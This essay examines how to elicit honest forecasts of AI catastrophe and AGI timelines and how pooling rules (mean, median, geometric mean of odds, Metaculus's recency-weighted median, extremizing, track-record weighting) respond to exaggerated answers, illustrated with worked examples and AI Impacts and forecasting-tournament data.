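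Paying only the most accurate respondents encourages people to exaggerate how far they differ from everyone else. A lottery avoids this by setting each person's chance of winning a $100 prize at 1 minus the squared error of her forecast. Someone who thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening has a 91% chance of winning if she reports 10%, and an 87% chance if she reports 30%. Honesty is the best strategy even for people who dislike risk, because the only possible outcomes are $100 and nothing.

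Like any squared-error score, the lottery penalizes small misstatements very little. Saying 15% while believing 10% costs 25 cents on average. If the organizer pays for only one of ten questions, drawn at random, the cost falls to 2.5 cents. The payment therefore works better when one person in six overstates by 30 points than when everyone overstates by five, though the average error is the same.

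### Measure the effect of paying

The organizer should offer the lottery to a random half of the respondents. The other half should get a $100 ticket with a similar chance of winning that doesn't depend on their answers, so that the two groups have different incentives but nearly the same expected pay. Both groups should hear about their tickets only after answering the policy questions.

The main comparison is the gap between the camps with and without the accuracy payment. Suppose that, without the payment, people who want AI to slow down give an average 40% chance of a billion-dollar incident and people who want it to speed up give 20%. If the averages with the payment are 37.5% and 22.5%, the payment has narrowed the gap from 20 points to 15, which is about the average effect in the political experiments.

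Detecting such an effect takes many people. A study needs about 15.7 × *s*²/*d*² people in each group to have an 80% chance of finding a difference of *d* points between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, where *s* is the standard deviation of the answers. The table assumes a standard deviation of 25 points, two camps of equal size and a correlation of 0.2 between any two answers by the same person.

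| True effect of payment | People needed with one question | People needed with ten questions |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's average moves by 5 points | 785 | 220 |
| Each camp moves 5 points towards the other | 785 | 220 |
| The gap between the camps narrows by 5 points | 3,140 | 880 |

The last row needs four times as many people as the others because each camp moves only 2.5 points. With ten questions, the organizer would need about 1,300 replies if a third of respondents belonged to neither camp. AI Impacts received 1,580 usable replies in its 2024 survey, so a similar organization could run the experiment. Prizes for 1,300 people with one $100 ticket each would cost about $110,000. Fifty dollars for each of the 2,778 respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey would come to about $139,000.

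The organizer should also report how far each camp moved, since exaggeration by both camps in the same direction would not show up in the gap between them. Once the questions resolve, the organizer can check whether payment brought either camp closer to the truth. Payment also makes people think harder, so recording how long they take would help. In an experiment by Karger and colleagues, people paid for accuracy took a median of 41 minutes, compared with 37 for those who were not.

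### Reciprocal scoring

For forecasts about 2100, the organizer could use reciprocal scoring, as the 2022 tournament did. The organizer would divide forecasters into two teams that cannot communicate and, within days, pay each member more the closer her forecast is to the other team's median. If that median is 8%, a forecaster who says 10% has a squared error of 0.0004, and one who says 30% has a squared error of 0.0484.

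Ruth does not know what the other team will say, but if she believes its members are careful and have much the same evidence as she does, her best guess at their median is her own best estimate of the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* says that accuracy is the natural answer to settle on if all the teams expect the others to aim for it.

Private information is a problem even among honest people. An employee who has seen an AI company's unpublished results does best to ignore them if the other team can't know about them. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams. If each of 50 opponents has a 10% chance of finding a piece of evidence, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. But large teams don't help with a company secret, which outsiders have almost no chance of finding.

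Karger and colleagues found in a randomized test that rewarding people for matching a panel of superforecasters produced forecasts about as accurate as rewarding them for accuracy. They recruited 1,284 people online to make ten forecasts for the end of June 2021 on subjects such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19. A third competed for prizes for accuracy, a third competed for prizes for coming closest to the panel, and the rest entered a random draw. The median forecaster beat the median in the random-draw group by 0.19 standard deviations in the accuracy group and 0.18 in the panel group. When the researchers scored the whole range of outcomes that people thought possible, instead of only their central forecasts, the advantage was 0.29 for the accuracy group and 0.19 for the panel group.

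Lehmann points out that this was not quite reciprocal scoring, because the participants were predicting a panel that they probably thought knew better than they did. Few of them would have had a reason to misreport an oil price, either. The experiment gives good evidence that the method makes people try harder, but little evidence about whether it makes partisans honest.

In the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues also asked two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters to predict each other's estimates of how many American lives various pandemic policies would save. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Seven of the 19 forecasters who answered an anonymous questionnaire said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though the average difference was only about 15%. Agreement between teams doesn't guarantee accuracy.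 The forecasters' median estimate of American COVID-19 deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the official count was just under 379,000.

Reciprocal scoring can give very misleading results when respondents belong to two loyal camps. Suppose that 60% of each team belongs to a camp that always says 30%, and 40% to one that always says 1%. If the teams are large, the median will almost certainly be 30%, so members of the 1% camp also maximize their pay by saying 30%, and the result looks like a consensus. If the camps are the same size, and a respondent thinks the other team's median is equally likely to be 30% or 1%, her best answer is 15.5%, a figure that neither camp believes.

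The theory behind the method also implies that a larger prize makes answers less honest. In Karger and colleagues' model, a forecaster who cares about both the truth and the prize states a weighted average of her own belief and the answer she expects from others. If Ruth believes 10%, expects others to say 30% and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth, she says 25%. Social pressure to conform works the same way as the prize.

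Karger and colleagues avoid this by recruiting people with strong forecasting records, whom others can expect to be unbiased. That makes sense for a panel of superforecasters, but a survey of AI researchers that chose respondents this way would lose many of the people whose views it is trying to find out.

### The Bayesian truth serum

The Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec proposed in 2004, pays people for giving answers that are more common than respondents predicted. Each person answers a multiple-choice question and estimates what share of the others will choose each option. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric average of its predicted shares. People also earn something for accurate predictions.

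The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Suppose the question is whether AI has at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100. People who think the answer is yes expect 50% of respondents to say yes, and people who think it is no expect 20% to. The table shows the scores that Ruth, who thinks yes, and a colleague who thinks no can expect from each answer if everyone else is honest.

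| | Expected share saying yes | Expected average prediction of that share | Score for saying yes | Score for saying no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 50% | 32% | +0.46 | −0.24 |
| Her colleague | 20% | 24% | −0.18 | +0.09 |

Ruth and her colleague both expect to earn more by telling the truth. Ruth thinks people who disagree with her underestimate how common her view is, and her colleague thinks the same about his own.

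Loyal camps again remove the incentive to answer honestly. If half the respondents always say yes, the other half always say no, and everyone knows this, all of them predict 50% and both answers score zero. If each camp instead overestimates its own size and predicts that 70% will give its answer, both answers score +0.09. In either case, if Ruth secretly stops believing her camp's answer, she loses nothing by continuing to give it.

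The method also has trouble with numerical forecasts. Lehmann describes a study that used it to score experts who forecast energy prices by choosing among seven ranges. Predictions that Australian oil prices would rise by 11% to 25%, or by more than 50%, earned high scores, but a prediction between those ranges earned a negative score. A survey that asked for the date of human-level AI could similarly reward people for saying 2030 or 2050 and penalize them for saying 2040.

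Lehmann finds that most tests of the truth serum have actually tested the effect of telling respondents that honest answers will earn them the most, without explaining how the scoring works. That claim alone often makes people more honest. In one study, people asked how much of their earnings they would give away said 77% on average, or 47% if they had heard the claim, while people who really had to pay gave 44%. In another study, 81% of students said they would vote for a donation, 66% said so after hearing the claim, and 40% voted for it when the money was real. Warning the students that people tend to overstate their generosity worked as well as the claim.

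The warning would suit a survey of AI researchers better than the claim, because the claim is true only if everyone else is honest and the method's other assumptions hold, and many AI researchers could work this out. Lehmann worries that people who discover this will stop trusting researchers' instructions.

There is less evidence for the scoring itself. Respondents who saw their truth-serum scores as they went along, without having heard the claim, became less likely to say they recognized made-up names. But players in a repeated game based on a related method quickly learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more, and players who got a flat fee were more truthful. Lehmann concludes that nobody should yet rely on these methods in science, policy or business.

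Most of these methods also assume that respondents don't care how their answers are used, but people suspect that advocacy-driven forecasters do. For these methods to work on a forecaster who wants to influence a law, the reward has to be worth more to her than the influence.

### Linking the two kinds of question

A third method, choice-matching, rewards honest answers to questions that won't resolve by pairing them with questions that will. Ruth states her probability of catastrophe and makes some short-range forecasts. Her pay depends partly on the accuracy of her own short-range forecasts and partly on the average accuracy of everyone who gave the same probability. She can expect to earn the most by answering honestly if she thinks the people who share her real view also make the best short-range forecasts.

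Unlike the other two methods, this one can make people lose money by siding with their camp. If Ruth says 30% with her camp but privately agrees with the sceptics, and thinks they forecast better, she loses money by staying with her camp. However, the superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament have been about equally accurate on questions that have resolved, so she may see no financial reason to leave. The method also needs short-range questions on which the camps really differ. Lehmann describes a Warsaw survey that paired support for solar panels with donations to reforestation. Only 54% of respondents thought the two went together, and 25% thought people who favoured one would be less keen on the other.

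### Honest answers that are still biased

Even if all these methods worked perfectly, they would not remove congenial inference, because someone who can think only of her own side's arguments is already answering honestly. Payment for accuracy may make her look for other arguments. Reciprocal scoring and the truth serum may not, because both compare her answers with other people's, and people in her camp are likely to remember the same arguments.

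*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes paying people for explanations that make their opponents more accurate. Suppose a sceptic gives a 20% chance that AI will pass some test next year, and raises it to 40% after reading Ruth's explanation. If AI passes, his squared error falls from 0.64 to 0.36, and Ruth earns 0.28. If it doesn't, his error rises from 0.04 to 0.16, and she loses 0.12. This gives her a reason to find arguments that will hold up with people who don't share her assumptions, and to drop those that only sound good to her friends. As with payments for accuracy, though, the scoring works only for events that people will live to see.

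## How far the choice of pooling rule limits the effect

Even a carefully designed survey will collect some expressive answers. The rule for pooling the answers into one published figure determines how far a few people can move that figure by stating extreme numbers. The rule can't correct much when most respondents lean the same way, or when respondents differ from the people who didn't answer.

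### Four ways to pool

The simplest rules are the mean and the median. A 10% trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest tenths of the forecasts and averages the rest.

The geometric mean of odds first converts each probability *p* to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), so a 10% chance becomes odds of 1 to 9. It then multiplies the odds of all *N* forecasts together, takes the *N*th root to get the pooled odds *o*, and converts that back to a probability with *o*/(1 + *o*). In an example from Adamczewski (2024), *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, pooling 1% and 10% this way gives 3.2%, and pooling 0.1% and 10% gives 1.0%. The arithmetic mean is about 5% in both cases, although 0.1% and 1% differ by a factor of ten.

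Suppose 90 people sincerely give their estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe. Thirty say 1%, thirty say 5% and thirty say 15%. The table shows what happens when ten more people state 99% to raise the alarm, or 0.01% to ridicule the idea.

| Pooling rule | 90 sincere forecasters | Ten more state 99% | Ten more state 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.0% | 16.2% | 6.3% |
| 10% trimmed mean | 6.8% | 7.8% | 6.0% |
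| Geometric mean of odds | 4.3% | 8.9% | 2.4% |
| Median | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Ten newcomers with very high forecasts more than double the mean, but ten with very low forecasts barely move it, because it starts at 7% and can't fall far. The geometric mean of odds about doubles with the high forecasts and nearly halves with the low ones. The trimmed mean barely changes here because the ten newcomers are exactly the tenth of forecasts that it leaves out. With 20 newcomers at 99%, the trimmed mean would be 17.2%, while the median would still be 5%.

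The geometric mean of odds is also sensitive to how close extreme forecasts are to 0% or 100%. If the ten alarmists say 99.99% instead of 99%, the arithmetic mean rises only from 16.2% to 16.3%, but the geometric mean of odds rises from 8.9% to 13.5%. If one person says 100%, the pooled figure is 100%, and if one person says 0%, it is 0%, whatever the others say. If one person says 0% and another says 100%, the pooled figure is undefined.

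*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that researchers in one large survey put the risk anywhere from 0% to 100%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, seven people put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at exactly 0%. Field contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who says 99%, with Yann LeCun, who thinks the probability is effectively zero. Anyone pooling those two views has to choose a number for "effectively zero". With 0.01%, the geometric mean of odds gives about 9%, and with 0.0001% it gives about 1%.

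Analysts can winsorize forecasts before pooling them, which means replacing the most extreme answers with milder ones, such as counting everything above 99% as 99% and everything below 1% as 1%. But the choice of limits can affect the result as much as the forecasts do, so Adamczewski rejects the method for headline figures.

### Where the median fails

The median protects against a minority only up to a point. In the worked pool, it stays at 5% until 29 people have joined at 99%, then rises to 10% with 30 and 15% with 31. The other rules do worse at that stage, with the mean at 30.6% and the geometric mean of odds at 24.6%. The median reaches 99% only when the newcomers outnumber everyone else.

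People near the middle can move the median much more easily. If nobody joins, but the thirty people who believe 5% all round up to 10% because it sounds more serious, the median doubles to 10%, while the mean rises only from 7.0% to 8.7%. This mild exaggeration by a third of the pool moves the median more than the 29 extreme newcomers could.

Pooling does not remove an exaggeration that everyone shares. If all 90 people double their odds, the median rises from 5% to about 9.5%, the mean from 7.0% to 12.5% and the geometric mean of odds from 4.3% to 8.3%. Supporters of the geometric mean of odds consider this a virtue, because if everyone learns a fact that should double their odds, the pooled odds double too. But the pooled odds also double if everyone doubles their odds to impress policymakers, and a formula based only on the forecasts can't distinguish the two cases.

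These rules also can't correct for who took part. Suppose the thirty people at 1% think the question is silly and don't reply. Everyone who remains is sincere, but the median rises from 5% to 10%, the mean from 7% to 10%, and the geometric mean of odds from 4.3% to 8.8%.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how large this effect might be. It reports how the audience of a Harvard event about AI risk answered a slightly reworded question from AI Impacts' survey of researchers. Before the event began, the audience's mean answer was 50.5% and its median was between 40% and 60%, while the researchers' mean had been 16.2% and their median 5%. Part of the difference may come from the wording and the two years between the surveys, but people who attend an event about AI risk are probably more worried than most. The audience's mean and median were also closer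 together than the researchers', even though the audience was less representative, so agreement between pooling rules is not good evidence of a sound sample.

### Metaculus's weighted median

Metaculus publishes a median weighted by recency. It takes each person's latest forecast, excluding bots by default, and numbers the forecasts from 1 (oldest) to *N* (newest). Forecast *n* gets a weight proportional to *e*^√*n*, and the median is the point with half the total weight on either side.

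With these weights, the ten newest of 100 forecasts hold 43% of the total. If the ten alarmists from the worked pool are the latest to join, and the sincere forecasts are evenly mixed by age, the published median is 15% instead of 5%. The table compares how many newcomers forecasting 99% it takes to move each kind of median.

| Published figure | Ordinary median | Metaculus's weighted median |
|---|---|---|
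| Rises from 5% to 15% | 31 newcomers | About 6 |
| Rises to 99% | 91 newcomers | 13 |

The number of newest forecasts needed to hold half the weight grows roughly with the square root of the size of the pool. On a yes-or-no question with 1,800 active forecasts, that would be the newest 57, or about 3% of the forecasters.

The effect of such a push may not last. If all 90 sincere forecasters renewed their forecasts afterwards, the ten alarmists' forecasts would become the oldest and hold 0.03% of the weight. But the alarmists could renew theirs too, and campaigners may be keener to return to a question than people with no stake in it. By default, Metaculus withdraws a forecast once 10% of the question's lifetime has passed, unless the forecaster renews it. This removes neglected forecasts, but it also leaves fewer for a determined group to outweigh.

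The formula treats 13 campaigners the same as 13 people who have just read important news. An ordinary median would be harder to manipulate but slower to react to news. For most of Metaculus's questions, speed probably matters more, because few people have an agenda on them.

### Extremizing

Some analysts extremize the pooled forecast, which means pushing it further from 50% by raising its odds to a power greater than 1. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that moves them to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Someone who knew both pieces would multiply the odds and get 16 to 1, or 94%. Averaging the two forecasts gives 80%, which is too cautious. But if both people had read the same article, 80% would be right.

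The effect on a pool that advocates have shifted depends on where the pool lies. With a power of 1.5, the geometric mean of odds in the worked pool changes as follows:

| | Without extremizing | With extremizing |
|---|---|---|
| 90 sincere forecasters | 4.3% | 1.0% |
| Ten more state 99% | 8.9% | 3.0% |

Extremizing makes both figures smaller, so the ten alarmists now add two percentage points instead of nearly five. But they now triple the figure instead of doubling it. When the shift moves the pool from one side of 50% to the other, extremizing also increases the difference in points. For example, if advocates have pushed a figure from 40% to 60%, extremizing turns 40% into 35% and 60% into 65%, so the shift grows from 20 points to 30.

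People in an AI camp read the same essays and often know each other's numbers, so their forecasts are far from independent. An extreme case is a panel of AI models. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered a survey question about the risk. The models have learned from much of the same text, which probably includes people's published estimates. An analyst who treated their answers as 241 independent forecasts and extremized the 10% by raising the odds to the power of 1.5 would publish 3.6%.

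Even on ordinary questions, the case for extremizing is mixed. It improves forecasts from a group that is habitually underconfident. Metaculus's forecasters clearly were before 2020, but much less so afterwards. One forecaster found that an extremizing power of 1.5 would have improved the pooled forecasts on recently resolved questions. A critic replied that one can always find a power that would have helped in the past. The critic chose the power that worked best on the last 100 questions and applied it to the ones that followed. Over about 200 questions, the result was almost indistinguishable from the ordinary median and the geometric mean of odds.

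### Dates and people who say "never"

Unlike catastrophe probabilities, which are easier to skew high, timeline forecasts are easier to skew late, because someone who wants AGI to seem remote can say the year 5000 or "never", while someone who wants it to seem close can't give a date before today.

Suppose nine people give the year by which they think AGI is 50% likely, and their answers are 2030, 2032, 2035, 2040, 2045, 2060, 2100, never and never. The median is the fifth answer, 2045, and finding it only requires placing "never" after every date. The mean can't be calculated without assigning a year to "never". It is 2082 if "never" counts as 2200, and 2705 if it counts as 5000. Leaving out the two people who said "never" gives a median of 2040 and a mean of 2049, but then the two strongest sceptics have no influence. If more than half of the group said "never", the median would be "never".

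*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports on an old survey that let experts pick any year from 2012 to 5000, or tick "never". The median year for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2040, and the mean was 2081. Adamczewski found a much larger gap between median and mean in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which let people type any number. The median researcher gave 70 years until a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation, and the mean was about 784,000 years. A few people must have typed enormous numbers, perhaps to mean "never" or as a joke.

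AI Impacts avoids this by averaging probabilities instead of years. For each future year, it takes the mean of respondents' probabilities that machines will have reached the milestone by then. A person who says "never" counts as 0% in every year, so in the group of nine the pooled probability could not exceed 78%. Averaging probabilities limits the sceptics' influence, but it gives people who expect AI very soon more influence over the early years. In 2023, the mean probability that machines could do every occupation within 20 years was 12.3%, and the median was 2%.

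Medians give the same answer whether one pools years or probabilities. Adamczewski uses them mainly for that reason and says he has very low confidence that they improve on the mean.

### The gap between mean and median in the AI surveys

Responses to AI Impacts' extinction questions show how much the choice of pooling rule matters in practice. The 2022 and 2023 figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), and the 2024 figures come from Portfolio.

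| Survey and version of the question | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, any AI advances | 15.7% | 5% |
| 2022, loss of control | 20.5% | 10% |
| 2023, any AI advances | 16.2% | 5% |
| 2023, loss of control | 19.4% | 10% |
| 2023, within 100 years | 14.4% | 5% |
| 2024, any AI advances | 18.3% | 10% |

In the 2023 survey, researchers' mean estimate of the risk is about two to three times the median, so a campaigner can cite the mean of 16%, an opponent can cite the median of 5%, and both will be quoting the survey correctly.

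The median doubled between 2023 and 2024, but the mean, which is less sensitive to round-number answers, rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. This suggests researchers became only slightly more worried. In both 2022 and 2023, the mean, like the median, was higher for loss of control than for any AI advances, so that contradiction is not just an effect of rounding.

A fully sincere group can produce the same gap between mean and median as a group that includes exaggerators, so the gap is not a reliable measure of exaggeration. The worked pool with ten alarmists has a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%, the same as the 2023 figures. A sincere group would have the same mean and median if 30 people believed 1%, 30 believed 5%, 20 believed 20%, 18 believed 50% and two believed 70%.

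The standard deviation of the answers was 23 points in the survey. It would be 28 points in the pool with alarmists and 19 points in the sincere group. So the high answers in 2023 were probably less bunched at the very top than in the pool with alarmists, but the spread doesn't show whether the people who gave them believed them.

### What the median costs

The median protects against insincere extremes because it ignores how extreme each forecast is. In the worked pool, the ten newcomers would affect the median equally whether they said 6% or 99%. This is desirable if they are campaigners. But if they work at an AI company and have seen alarming test results that nobody else has, the published figure stays at 5% and leaves out the most important information in the pool.

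Suppose a reader thinks the risk is 99% if the ten know something decisive and 5% if they don't. If she thinks there is more than about a 6% chance that they do, her own estimate is closer to the mean of 16.2% than to the median of 5%. Many people would give ten insiders at least that chance of knowing something decisive, but far fewer would give it to ten strangers on the internet.

The median also responds slowly to a warning. If the thirty people at 15% read a new report and raise their forecasts to 60%, the mean rises from 7% to 22%, but the median doesn't change. Someone watching only the median wouldn't see the alarm until it had spread to half the forecasters.

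The mean also has an advantage when people disagree because they assume different things. Ruth, the imaginary researcher, stated 30%, which was the mean of her 50% without regulation and her 10% with it. The geometric mean of odds would give 25%, which is wrong because that method treats two possible futures as two opinions about the same future. If some respondents assume regulation and others don't, the mean is the natural way to combine their forecasts, provided that the share of respondents making each assumption roughly matches its probability.

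Medians can also produce figures that don't add up to 100%. Suppose three people divide 100% among three possible futures, and each gives 80% to a different one and 10% to each of the others. The median for every future is 10%, so the three medians add up to 30%. Metaculus warns that the figures on its groups of related questions may not add up to 100%.

### Results on questions that have resolved

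The rules differ less on ordinary questions than these examples suggest. In a comparison on 856 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, with the same recency weights throughout, the average squared errors were:

| Pooling rule | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 |
| Median | 0.121 |
| Mean | 0.122 |

The geometric mean of odds was the most accurate pooling rule, but its typical error was about 34 percentage points, against 35 for the others. A forecaster who always said 50% would score 0.250. Half of the questions had 78 forecasters or fewer. In related tests on the same platform, giving more weight to better or more recent forecasters made more difference than the choice of pooling formula.

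These results support using the geometric mean of odds when forecasters mostly want to be right and are scored within a few years. They offer little support for using it on extinction questions, where some forecasters may be performing for an audience and a single forecast of 0% or 100% makes the result unusable.

The tests also suggest that a correction for a known bias can stop working. Metaculus's forecasters used to overestimate how often events would happen, and taking the geometric mean of their probabilities, which pulled every pooled figure downwards, at first beat the alternatives. When the rule's advocate reran the test later, the advantage had gone. Adjusting a pool of AI forecasts for exaggeration carries the same risk, and there are no resolved questions to show when the adjustment has stopped working.

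### Publish the answers, split by group

Depending on the pooling rule, an analyst can honestly report 5.0%, 7.8%, 8.9% or 16.2% from the same 100 forecasts. An analyst with a cause can therefore shift the result by choosing the rule, as the ten alarmists tried to do with their answers. Whoever runs a survey should announce the pooling rule before seeing the results and publish the anonymous answers, or at least their distribution, so that others can try a different rule.

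A few numbers can convey most of the distribution. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports that a quarter of the answers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey were at or below 1%, half at or below 10% and three-quarters at or below 25%. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything. Knowing about this disagreement is more useful to a legislator than being told that "researchers say 10%". One of his readers argues that the disagreement matters less than it seems, since a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same policy. That may be true for deciding whether to act at all, but less so for comparing AI with pandemics or nuclear war.

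For timelines, Adamczewski suggests saying that the median expert gives a 20% chance that machines will be able to do all tasks or occupations by 2048, and that the middle half of experts range from 1% to 60%. For some later years, he finds that answers about occupations form two clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%, so a single pooled figure of around 50% would describe a view that hardly anyone holds.

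The organizer should also publish separate figures for each group, whether respondents are grouped by job (academics, company employees, AI safety workers) or by whether they want AI to slow down or speed up. If the ten alarmists had all come from one campaign group, readers would see a median of 99% for the ten campaigners and 5% for the other 90, and could decide how much weight to give each. Without the split, the published figure depends on how many people from each group happened to reply. If 51 people say 5% and 50 say 40%, the median is 5%, but two more replies from the second group would raise it to 40%.

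Splitting results gives partisans more numbers to choose from. Adamczewski looked at 20 papers that cited the 2023 survey. Seven of them gave a date for human-level AI, and six of those gave only the date for tasks, which is decades earlier than the date for occupations. He argues that presenting both results mostly helps readers pick whichever suits them, and prefers a single combined estimate, which came to 2073.

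Whatever the organizer does, one number will probably be quoted more than the others. For a probability of catastrophe, the median is the safest number to lead with if the organizer suspects that some respondents are campaigning. The same sentence should also give the mean and the range of the middle half of the responses, because newspapers seldom quote a second sentence.

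## What weighting by track record can and cannot correct

The pooling rules described so far ignore whether a forecaster has been right before. Track-record weighting gives more influence to people whose past forecasts scored well. In principle, it also penalizes expressive answers without anyone having to guess at motives, because under a proper scoring rule, shading a forecast away from what one believes lowers one's score on average when the question resolves. The size of the penalty depends on how many questions resolve and whether people shade their answers to those questions.

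### Building weights from scores

*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes methods that can pool any set of forecasts, such as the simple average, from customized methods that need data on past performance. The Good Judgment Project made the best-known use of such data. It was a research team in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, the US intelligence research agency, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. According to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, several teams forecast the same events, which were a few weeks to several months away. The Good Judgment Project identified its most accurate members, the original superforecasters, and gave their forecasts more weight while still counting everyone else's.

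A simple method weights each person by the inverse of their average squared error on resolved questions, so someone with twice the error gets half the weight. Suppose every scored event has a 20% chance of happening. An honest forecaster who says 20% has an average squared error of 0.16, and someone who adds *d* to every forecast averages 0.16 + *d*².

| Overstatement on every scored question | Average squared error | Weight relative to an honest forecaster | Questions needed to notice |
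|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.17 | 0.94 | 256 |
| 30 points | 0.25 | 0.64 | 28 |
| 57 points | 0.48 | 0.33 | 8 |

The last column gives the number of independent questions (16 × 0.2 × 0.8/*d*²) needed for the extra error to typically reach twice its standard error. A forecaster who exaggerates mildly loses almost no weight, and detecting the exaggeration takes hundreds of questions.

In the pool from the discussion of pooling rules, 90 sincere forecasters average 7% and ten others state 99%. Weights change the mean as follows:

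| Weight of each of the ten, relative to the others | Weighted mean |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0% |
| One third | 10.3% |
| 1 (ordinary records) | 16.2% |
| 2 (very good records) | 23.7% |

Weighting does not correct the distortion if the ten have ordinary records, and makes it worse if they have very good ones. For their weight to fall to a third under the simple rule, they would have to repeatedly forecast 77% for events with a 20% chance. The median stays at 5% in all four cases.

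Some platforms punish extreme errors more severely. Metaculus uses logarithmic scores, including a Baseline score on which a constant forecast of 50% earns zero. Someone who says 99% for the whole life of a question earns about 99 points if the event happens and loses about 564 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is 10% can expect to gain 53 points by saying 10% and to lose 498 by saying 99%. Few people who care at all about their score would make such forecasts often.

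### Metaculus's weighted prediction

For years Metaculus calculated the Metaculus Prediction alongside its community median. The algorithm gave more weight to people with better records and extremized the result. For questions that resolved in 2021, Metaculus reports an average squared error of 0.107 for the Metaculus Prediction and 0.108 for the community median.

The weighted forecast did better on some AI questions. Metaculus analyzed all its resolved AI questions and found the following average errors, where lower is better. The score for numerical questions, such as dates and quantities, is comparable to a squared error.

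| | 64 yes-or-no questions | 88 numerical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Community median | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Naive baseline | 0.250 | 0.172 |

The naive baseline assigns 50% to every yes-or-no question and treats every value in a numerical question's range as equally likely. The weighted forecast was more accurate than the median on yes-or-no questions and slightly less accurate on numerical ones. Metaculus's staff noted that the crowd had been overconfident on the worst numerical questions, and that extremizing had increased the overconfidence. Because the algorithm both weighted and extremized forecasts, these results don't isolate the effect of weighting.

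A Metaculus employee tested whether selecting forecasters by track record improves the pooled forecast. For each yes-or-no question, he ranked forecasters by a reputation score based on how they had done relative to others on earlier questions. He then compared the pooled forecast of the top 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30 with that of everyone else. The top five did worse than the rest. The top 30 did better only on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters, and no top group clearly beat the full community.

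Removing the people with the worst records made the community's forecast slightly less accurate. New users started with a reputation just below zero, so this may have removed mainly newcomers rather than bad forecasters. Small groups also update less often, so their forecasts become stale. More generally, weights estimated from past data are so noisy that a simple average often does better, a problem statisticians call the "forecast combination puzzle."

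Few of the people with poor records on these ordinary questions were probably campaigning, so the test provides little evidence about how well weighting would work against a group that deliberately skews its forecasts. It does suggest that an analyst who discards low scorers to remove campaigners will also lose some useful forecasts.

Metaculus retired its forecast weighted by track record in November 2024 and now shows it only in a tool for comparing pooling methods. The recency-weighted median it publishes ignores who made each forecast. Scores still determine leaderboards, medals and prize money. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* describes them as an incentive for people "to predict their true beliefs". A bad record can therefore embarrass a forecaster without reducing their influence on the crowd's date for AGI.

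### How accurate the crowd is on AI

The community median's error of 0.207 on 64 AI questions started an argument about whether the crowd was any better than chance. An earlier calculation from fewer questions had given 0.237, close to the naive baseline's 0.25. Metaculus replied that a perfectly calibrated forecaster, whose 70% predictions come true 70% of the time, can still score badly on hard questions. In its simulation, a perfectly calibrated crowd did worse than 0.207 on those questions nearly a quarter of the time.

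The Metaculus community also did better than a simple rule. *Metaculus predictions are much better than low information* tested a rule that predicts from how often earlier questions in the same category resolved "yes". On AI questions, the rule's error was 0.248 and the community's was 0.210. Across all subjects the community's error was 0.127, so either AI questions are harder to predict or the community is worse at predicting them.

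These scores are only loosely related to forecasts of AGI or catastrophe. The AI category includes questions about export bans, company funding and the popularity of research fields, and Metaculus warns that a good record across the category does not guarantee accuracy on any particular question. Metaculus also had little evidence about long-range forecasts on any topic. In March 2023, one analyst found only eight resolved yes-or-no questions on which he could score forecasts made five years before the question resolved.

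### The resolved questions from the 2022 tournament

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides the most relevant evidence, because the same people forecast both the chance of human extinction and short-range questions that have since resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* (2025) covers the 38 questions with known answers, out of 172 by the institute's count. These 38 concern AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons.

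The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual forecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. Pooling forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing between the groups did. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still didn't beat the algorithm that extended the trend.

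The groups were equally accurate overall despite large errors on AI. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what happened on four measures of AI progress.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Top score on MATH (contest mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Top score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Top score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
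| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts made larger errors than superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

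In both fields, the specialists expected faster change than the superforecasters did. This made the AI specialists' forecasts more accurate and the climate specialists' forecasts less accurate. People may choose a field because they expect a lot to happen in it, so a specialist's forecast of fast change doesn't necessarily reflect knowledge, even when it turns out to be right.

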